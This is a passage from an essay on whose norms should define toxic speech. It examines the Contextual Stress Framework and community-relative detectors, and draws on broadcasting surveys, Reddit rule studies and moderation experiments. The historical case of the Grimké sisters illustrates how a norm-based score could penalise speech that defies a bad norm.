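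This bias would distort comparisons between communities. For example, members of a forum for advice constantly write "you" to one another, while members of a forum for complaints about politicians write "they". A model like Haiku could rate the advice forum as more toxic even if both forums have the same norms and their members break them equally often. A moderator who wants to use local rules therefore has to check the model against members' own judgements, which still requires local examples.

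### A community that permits abuse

Better programs would not resolve the hardest version of the objection, which concerns communities that approve of abuse. If a community's norm is to insult a certain group, a program that classifies speech by local norms will classify those insults as acceptable.

Wloch and colleagues describe how this can happen with an earlier program, OMCA, which represents each community by the average of its posts. In a forum where most posts are hostile, a hateful comment is close to the average, so OMCA may classify it as normal. Their example is r/TumblrInAction, a subreddit that mocked progressive politics until Reddit banned it for breaking the site's policy on hate. OMCA did not flag three comments from this forum that GASTON classified as hateful. GASTON represents a community by its members, and Wloch and colleagues suppose that many members of this one were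 also active in other hostile forums, which made GASTON more likely to flag borderline comments.

Three comments are very little evidence, and Wloch and colleagues didn't test their explanation. One of the three also seems a poor example of hate. Its writer apparently imagines being turned down by a partner for being transgender, and would be hurt but understanding. The writer uses a slur, but only to describe the sort of hatred they would not excuse. If that reading is right, OMCA classified the comment more accurately than GASTON did, and GASTON may have classified it as hate because of the people its author associated with.

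The 2023 definition can lead to a mistake like OMCA's. If its "accepted" norms are the forum's own, an insult that everyone there approves of doesn't contradict them, so it isn't toxic, however much it hurts the person it is about. The 2026 version is better because it gives that person a separate score.

Suppose ten drivers at Ana's firm share a private chat, and Priya is the only woman among them. Someone posts a crude joke about her body. The nine men enjoy it, perceive no breach and feel no stress, so each scores zero. Priya rates the breach at 0.9 and her stress is also 0.9, so her score is the product of the two, 0.81.

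With equal weights, Priya's score counts for a tenth, and the group's weighted score, T, is 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. If her score counts for half and the men share the other half, T is 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405. A website that hid messages scoring above 0.35 would keep the joke in the first case and hide it in the second. Priya's score would need a weight of more than about 0.43 for the website to hide the joke.

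Choosing the weights is a moral decision that the definition leaves open, and no experiment could show what Priya's weight should be. Berezin and colleagues allow several kinds of weight but require none. A weight can reflect how much of a message each reader sees, how relevant the reader is, or how researchers drew their sample. If the aim is protection, it can also give more importance to vulnerable people and to targets.

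The men could also remove Priya from the chat before posting the joke. All nine remaining readers would then score zero, so T would be zero with any weights. Berezin and colleagues let researchers include people other than the known readers, such as members of the group a message is about, so a researcher could estimate how Priya would react if she saw the joke. But including her is another choice of the same kind. Her estimated reaction also misses part of what is wrong with the joke, because nine colleagues may take her less seriously at work after reading it, whether or not she ever finds out.

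### Three answers

There are at least three ways to decide whose norms should count.

| Answer | Whose norms count | The joke about Priya | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativist | Those of the community where people speak | Acceptable in the chat | A majority can permit abuse of a minority |
| Universal minimum | The community's, within limits that apply everywhere | Unacceptable if it crosses a limit | Somebody has to justify the limits |
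| Target-centred | Those of the person the speech is about | Highly toxic | Fair criticism can also upset its target |

The relativist answer works well for harmless differences. On this view, the ordinary tweets in African American English that early detectors flagged are not toxic, and neither is drivers' swearing in the loading bay. The answer is weaker when communities overlap. The ten drivers belong to a chat, a firm with a rule against belittling colleagues, and a country with laws on harassment at work. A relativist has to say which of these communities sets the standard, and always choosing the smallest would let any group of bullies exempt itself from the wider rules by starting a chat.

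Some people favour relativism because they think outsiders shouldn't impose their values on others. That is a respectable reason, but it is also a norm about how communities should treat one another, and its supporters presumably want it to apply everywhere. If so, they already accept one universal rule and can hardly object to a universal minimum in principle.

Reddit's arrangement resembles a universal minimum. Subreddits make their own rules, but none of them can opt out of the content policy, and Reddit banned r/TumblrInAction under it. Wide agreement isn't enough to justify a limit, so the macro norms can't simply be adopted as the limits, even though moderators nearly everywhere on the site enforce them. If every village in a region expected women to keep silent in council, that custom would be a macro norm there. A better basis is a reason that doesn't depend on how many people accept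 it, such as Simester and von Hirsch's view that people have a claim not to be deliberately demeaned. The joke about Priya violates that claim even if nine out of ten people laugh.

People who agree that there should be a minimum may still disagree about its content. Berezin and colleagues note that the United Nations' 2019 strategy on hate speech gives a working definition but stresses that international law has no agreed one. The Rabat Plan of Action, a 2012 UN document, gives a test for deciding when speech amounts to incitement, based on the speech's context, speaker, intent, content, reach and likelihood of causing harm. So even a rule that applies everywhere has to take local circumstances into account, and moderators would still argue about cases near the limit.

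The target-centred answer is to ask Priya, which avoids these arguments. This method can detect abuse that a majority has learned to enjoy, and it needs no theory of universal rights. Its weakness is that it can also protect wrongdoers. Suppose the tenth member of the chat is instead a foreman called Colin, and the other nine post evidence that he has been falsifying the lorries' safety records. Colin regards this as a betrayal and can't sleep. He too rates the breach at 0.9, and his stress is 0.9. T is again 0.081 with equal weights and 0.405 if his reaction counts for half, so a filter set to protect Priya would also block the evidence against Colin.

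Berezin and colleagues recognize this danger. They list whistleblowing, satire and replies to hate speech among the things that need particular care, and they leave the decision to remove a message to a separate policy. That policy can't rely on the scores, which are identical in the two cases. It needs a reason to treat Priya's complaint as better than Colin's, and a universal minimum can supply one, because a claim not to be demeaned doesn't include a claim to keep one's misconduct secret. The target's score is still useful for finding messages that the majority would never report. A moderator who sees 0.81 beside one name and zero beside nine others knows which messages to check, but still has to read what the drivers wrote.

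## When norms change over time

The accounts department and the loading bay have different norms today, and each may also have had different norms in the past. Suppose Ana finds an office memo from 1958 that reads, "The girls will make tea for Thursday's visitors and should try to look gay." She can look up "gay" in a dictionary and find that it meant "cheerful". A dictionary won't help her with "the girls", because the phrase meant the women in the office then and would mean the same now. The norm has changed, so a manager may no longer call grown women girls and expect them to make the tea.

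A program that judges old text has to allow for both kinds of change. It can look up what a word used to mean, but someone has to find out what people used to accept.

### "Nice" in the fourteenth century

In 2023 Berezin and colleagues wrote that the word "nice" is fine in modern English but "should be considered toxic" in letters from the fourteenth century, because it then meant "foolish". The word did have that meaning, and it came into English through French from the Latin for "ignorant". They offer it as evidence that norms vary over time, but it shows only that a meaning changed, since calling a neighbour foolish was presumably rude in 1380 and still is.

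Berezin and colleagues' own definition doesn't make "nice" toxic in old letters either, even where it meant "foolish". Under that definition, speech has to break an accepted norm and thereby cause stress, and "foolish" often does neither. A merchant might write that he was foolish to buy wool before the fair, or a son might ask his father to excuse a foolish question. Marking "nice" as toxic in both letters would mean relying on a list of toxic words for that period. In 2026 Berezin and colleagues used the example more carefully, citing "nice" to show that a word's emotional associations can shift and no longer saying that the old letters are toxic.

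Some old letters must contain real insults. Suppose that more than six centuries ago one landowner wrote to another, "You are a nice man and your father was nicer," and the recipient was furious. Researchers can't measure his pulse or ask him what rule he thought the writer had broken. They could attach a heart monitor to the archivist who reads the letter today, but the archivist's calm wouldn't show how the landowner reacted. In the Contextual Stress Framework, the two readings are separate events with separate scores, and researchers have to infer the landowner's score.

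The 2023 method for doing this is to train a language model on texts from the period and then look for hostile reactions in them. Surviving texts are a poor sample of reactions. Most people in the fourteenth century couldn't write, and a tenant who could had reason not to tell his landlord how much an insult hurt. Some website readers also leave no written reaction, but researchers can survey them.

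The period also has to be short enough to have one set of norms. The seventeenth century, which Berezin and colleagues give as an example, is too long. Parliament closed the theatres in 1642 and they reopened in 1660, so a model trained on the whole century would blend the standards of people who thought plays sinful with those of people who attended them.

It's also unclear whom such a label would help. The argument for the definition starts from the wish to spare people stress, and it is too late to spare the landowner. A historian might still want to know which letters gave offence. But a company that cleans old text before training a language model wants to protect the people who will read the model's output today, and "nice" won't upset them.

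### Swearing and slurs on British television

Researchers can ask living people directly about changing standards. Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasting, commissioned studies of attitudes to offensive language in 2010, 2016, 2021 and 2026. Participants judge whether words are acceptable before and after the "watershed" at 9pm, before which television should generally not show material unsuitable for children.

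Ipsos' *Attitudes to potentially offensive language on TV and radio* reports that discriminatory and racist words were already the least acceptable in the 2016 study. Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021) describes increasingly relaxed attitudes to swearing and growing worry about discriminatory language, particularly about race. Participants in Ofcom's *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026) also felt that society had become more tolerant of swearing and less tolerant of discrimination.

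A detector trained on British opinions from 2010 would therefore probably be too strict about swearing and too lenient about slurs. Raising or lowering its threshold would reduce one of these errors but make the other worse.

The surveys are better evidence for the direction of these trends than for their size. In 2021, 368 people rated 186 words each. In 2026, Ofcom surveyed 4,289 people about 183 terms, and at least 1,000 people rated each term. A difference in a word's rating between the two surveys could therefore come from the change of method. Much of the evidence about trends also consists of participants' beliefs about how society has changed, which may be wrong. Those beliefs still matter in Bicchieri's account of norms. If enough viewers believe nobody minds swearing any more, the norm against it will weaken, even if many of them privately dislike it as much as ever.

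Some participants in 2021 thought they had heard too much swearing to be shocked by it. One said, "We've become so desensitised." This is Joyce's situation on a national scale. Each swear word adds a little to people's experience of swearing, so swearing causes them less stress and its toxicity score falls.

Such trends may not continue. New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority (BSA) has run similar surveys for more than 25 years. BSA's *Language That May Offend In Broadcasting* (2026) reports that tolerance of strong language fell between 2021 and late 2025, partly reversing a long rise. BSA's *Public views on offensive language harden, racial slurs least accepted* reports that more than half of the 26 terms in both surveys became less acceptable, so a program that had projected the earlier rise forward would have been wrong about most of them. The share of people who called the n-word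 totally unacceptable rose from 65% to 70%.

### Twelve years of Reddit rules

Online communities change faster than national audiences, and many of them write their rules down. In *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) collected archived rule pages from 2,281 subreddits, covering January 2011 to July 2023. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the rules into twelve categories. The model's labels matched the majority label of three human coders on 67% of a test sample, roughly as well as the coders agreed with one another.

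Communities' rules grew in number over time. In each year from 2011 to 2013, between 37% and 51% of the communities whose rules first appeared in the archive had few rules of any kind. Later communities mostly started with a ready-made set. Existing communities moved to heavier regulation 1,160 times and to lighter regulation 796 times.

Van Koevering and colleagues compared the stability of different kinds of rules by counting the month-to-month changes in the number of rules in each category. They divided that count by the total number of rules in the category across all monthly snapshots. Higher scores mean more change. Rules about harassment and civility scored 0.70, rules about hate speech 0.82 and rules about enforcement 1.08. They conclude that communities agree on basic etiquette and rarely revise it, while moderators keep adjusting hate-speech rules to close loopholes.

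The figures don't support this very strongly. The first two are fairly close, and the count of changes includes a community's first adoption of a rule, so a category that is spreading to new communities will look unstable even if nobody edits the wording. The method also counts rules without comparing what they require. "Be civil" could stay on a page for twelve years while members changed their minds about what was civil. Similarly, British viewers in 2010 and 2026 might have agreed that broadcasters should avoid gross offence but disagreed about which words cause it.

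A subreddit with more rules doesn't necessarily have stricter members. A subreddit's size was the most consistent predictor of whether it adopted a rule, probably because large groups have to write down what small ones can settle informally. Reddit's own actions also affected what moderators wrote. When the company banned a number of subreddits in 2020, communities became less likely to copy one another's rules against hate speech. Van Koevering and colleagues think moderators needed such rules less once Reddit was enforcing its own. A researcher who estimated norms from new rules alone might have concluded that opposition to hate speech was fading, even though Reddit was becoming stricter about it.

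### How breaches change norms

Rules and surveys record norms at intervals, but much of the change happens in ordinary exchanges, when somebody breaks a norm and other people respond or don't. *Bottom-up influences on social norms* (2024), an article by the psychologist Gerben van Kleef that Berezin and colleagues cited in 2026, is about how observers' responses to a transgression can maintain or change a norm. If the managers in the loading bay had scolded Victor for shaking Marek's hand, the custom would probably have survived his visit. If they had shrugged, the next auditor could have done the same with less risk. In McTernan's terms, people renegotiate one another's standing in such moments.

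Changing norms complicate any measure based on replies. PONOS treats a hostile reply as evidence that a message broke a norm, but later readers also learn what the norm is from that reply, or from the lack of one.

Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter (2018), in *Normative change and culture of hate*, tested how seeing hostile comments, or seeing others disapprove of them, affects what people write. They built an online forum and paid 180 people in Germany three euros each to comment on nine pictures about feminism, refugees, poverty, and gay and transgender rights. Each participant saw earlier comments that the researchers had selected. Some participants saw a mixture of friendly, neutral and hostile comments. For others, the researchers removed the hostile comments, showed only the friendly ones, or left the hostile ones in place with rebukes such as "this is a prejudiced judgment". Participants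 did not know that any comments were missing.

Three raters who didn't know which version a participant had seen then scored the 1,469 usable new comments from 1 (very friendly) to 9 (very hostile). The table gives the difference in average score from the mixed version and the number of comments that scored 7 or more.

| Earlier comments on display | Difference in average hostility | Very hostile new comments |
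|---|---|---|
| Friendly, neutral and hostile | (comparison group) | 24 (5.9%) |
| Hostile comments removed | −0.39 | 4 (1.0%) |
| Friendly comments only | −0.40 | 15 (4.1%) |
| Hostile comments with rebukes | −0.14 | 18 (4.4%) |

Removing hostile comments made later comments less hostile, while rebuking them made a difference small enough to be due to chance. Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter suggest that people in online conversations are influenced more by what others do (a descriptive norm, in Cialdini's terms) than by what others disapprove of.

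The experiment was too small to establish that rebukes don't work. The true difference for rebukes could plausibly be anywhere from −0.45 to +0.17, a range that includes the effect of removal. Participants also had no reason to fear a rebuke, because nobody could answer them. Few people wrote very hostile comments. In the group that saw only friendly comments, one person wrote seven of the fifteen very hostile ones.

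The result for removal is more secure, and it is a problem for a definition that takes the norms of an exchange as given. A moderator who deletes a message also affects what the next visitor thinks is acceptable there. If Tom, the director, had every criticism of management deleted from the staff forum, new employees would see none and might conclude that their colleagues didn't write such things. An employee who then complained about unpaid overtime would seem to be breaking a norm, and readers might give the complaint a high ν, partly because of Tom's earlier deletions.

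Complaining may be one of the main ways members get rules changed. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, followed 316 subreddits that had each had a public quarrel about moderators. Over periods averaging 37 days, a subreddit's rules changed 10% of the time and its moderator team changed 31% of the time. These changes were more common when members posted more negative comments about the moderators, but hardly more common when active members left. The study can't show that the complaints caused the changes, since one scandal could produce both. If they did, and a filter removed hostile remarks about moderators, unhappy members' main remaining option would be to leave, which seems to change very little.

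### Raw and processed offence

Enforcement may also change how people react to what they read. Simpson argues that laws against offensive conduct can make people more inclined to take offence. This argument depends on distinguishing two stages of the reaction.

Raw offence is an immediate, unreflective aversion, such as a flinch at a foul smell or a coarse word. Processed offence lasts longer and depends on what people think the event meant. In one of Simpson's examples, Ann unexpectedly sees a man's genitals in public. Her first reaction is much the same whether he is a flasher or a sportsman whose shorts have split. Afterwards she may brood for weeks about the flasher, who targeted her, but forget the sportsman by evening.

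Simpson then reasons that people's interpretations depend partly on what their society treats as serious, which the law helps to determine. Restrictions on smoking, for example, helped to turn a glamorous habit into a seedy one. When a law restricts conduct because it offends people, they take this as a sign that feeling offended is important, so more of their raw offence will become processed offence. They needn't be pretending or looking for trouble. Simpson calls this the Backfiring Problem. It should affect laws against noise or stench less, because noise and stench bother people in much the same way everywhere.

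The argument is about law, but it also applies to moderation. Suppose the staff forum adds a button marked "Report toxic language" beside every message. Ana reads Marek's "damn lorry's broken down again". Last year she would have winced and gone back to work, with ν at 0.3, σ at 0.1 and a product of 0.03. Now the button makes her think her reaction might matter. She rereads the message, wonders whether he meant it for her, and ends up with ν at 0.5 and σ at 0.3. The product is 0.15, five times as high for the same message. If the moderator takes the increase as evidence that the forum is getting worse and adds more warnings, this enforcement could further raise the scores it was meant to reduce.

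Simpson admits that this depends partly on facts nobody has established. A rule might prevent more offence than it creates. In Álvarez-Benjumea and Winter's experiment, removing hostile comments led to fewer new ones, which is some evidence of prevention, but they didn't ask whether readers became more sensitive. The British surveys suggest that regulation isn't the strongest influence, because people have become calmer about swearing and more concerned about discriminatory language, though Ofcom's rules cover both. Simpson could reply that people would have become calmer about swearing even faster without the rules, but that would be hard to test.

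Greater sensitivity is sometimes an improvement, as in Simpson's example of sexual harassment. Rules against it may strengthen victims' sense of grievance, which is welcome because the conduct wrongs them and they used to play it down. The apprentice whom the drivers mock every day scores zero because he thinks nobody has broken a rule. If the firm's new button persuaded him otherwise, the score would jump even though the drivers' behavior hadn't changed. A moderator who sees scores rise after a new rule can't tell from the scores whether people have become touchier or have stopped excusing mistreatment.

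### The Grimké sisters

In 1837 the Congregational ministers of Massachusetts issued a pastoral letter against women who spoke in public as reformers. It named nobody, but its main targets were Sarah and Angelina Grimké, sisters from a slaveholding family in South Carolina who were touring the state and lecturing against slavery to audiences of men and women.

The lectures broke a norm that most respectable people in Massachusetts accepted, and the letter shows that the ministers perceived a grave breach. We can only guess how much stress they felt, for the same reason we can only guess the landowner's. If ν was 0.9 and σ was 0.6, the product is 0.54, so the lectures were fairly toxic for the ministers. The 2023 definition gives the same result.

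The woman who spoke up in the village council was in a similar position, but the norm the Grimkés broke later changed. An American audience today would score the same lectures close to zero. The norm changed partly because women kept breaking it until audiences got used to hearing them. A score based on accepted norms is highest for the first people to defy a bad norm, because nearly everyone still believes in it, and lower for those who follow. A filter that acted on such scores would have silenced the Grimkés first, and later audiences would have had fewer chances to get used to women speaking. A high score would not have shown that the lectures endangered society, since, as Hart told Devlin, a society can survive a change in its morality.

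Berezin and colleagues can reply that the framework measures "perceived violation, not objective violation", and that enforcement is a separate matter. They list activism among the kinds of speech that need particular care, and they want people to be able to seek human review or appeal when a decision could seriously affect them. On this view, the score of 0.54 measures how the ministers reacted, not whether they were right. A historian with such scores for each decade could trace how quickly the opposition faded.

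This would be convincing if the score had a neutral name and nobody acted on it. But "toxic" means poisonous, and calling a lecture poisonous blames the lecturer. The 2026 paper also describes toxicity detection as measuring "situated communicative harm". Saying that the sisters harmed the ministers takes the ministers' side, because in Feinberg's terms the ministers suffered offence at most.

Websites also use such scores to decide what to remove. When companies use them to filter training text for language models, there may be no separate decision about each document, because the collections are too large for people to check. A program can discard everything that scores above a threshold, and if that includes a lecture, there is no one to appeal its removal.

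Human review is a better safeguard, but it depends on the reviewers. In Massachusetts in 1837, a committee of respected citizens would probably have included several ministers. Ministers condemned the sisters without a toxicity score, so the framework would not be the only cause of such a verdict. It might have helped a little by showing that the high scores came from the clergy and that many women in the hall were untroubled. But the ministers' letter could have scored just as high for the sisters, who had reason to see it as an insult. Sarah Grimké answered it in a series of letters on the equality of the sexes, published in 1838.

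A policy could require moderators to say whom a message has wronged or endangered before they remove it, so that a high toxicity score alone would not be enough. The ministers would have had an answer, because their letter warned of lasting injury to the character of women, so a moderator would have had to ask them for evidence of that injury.
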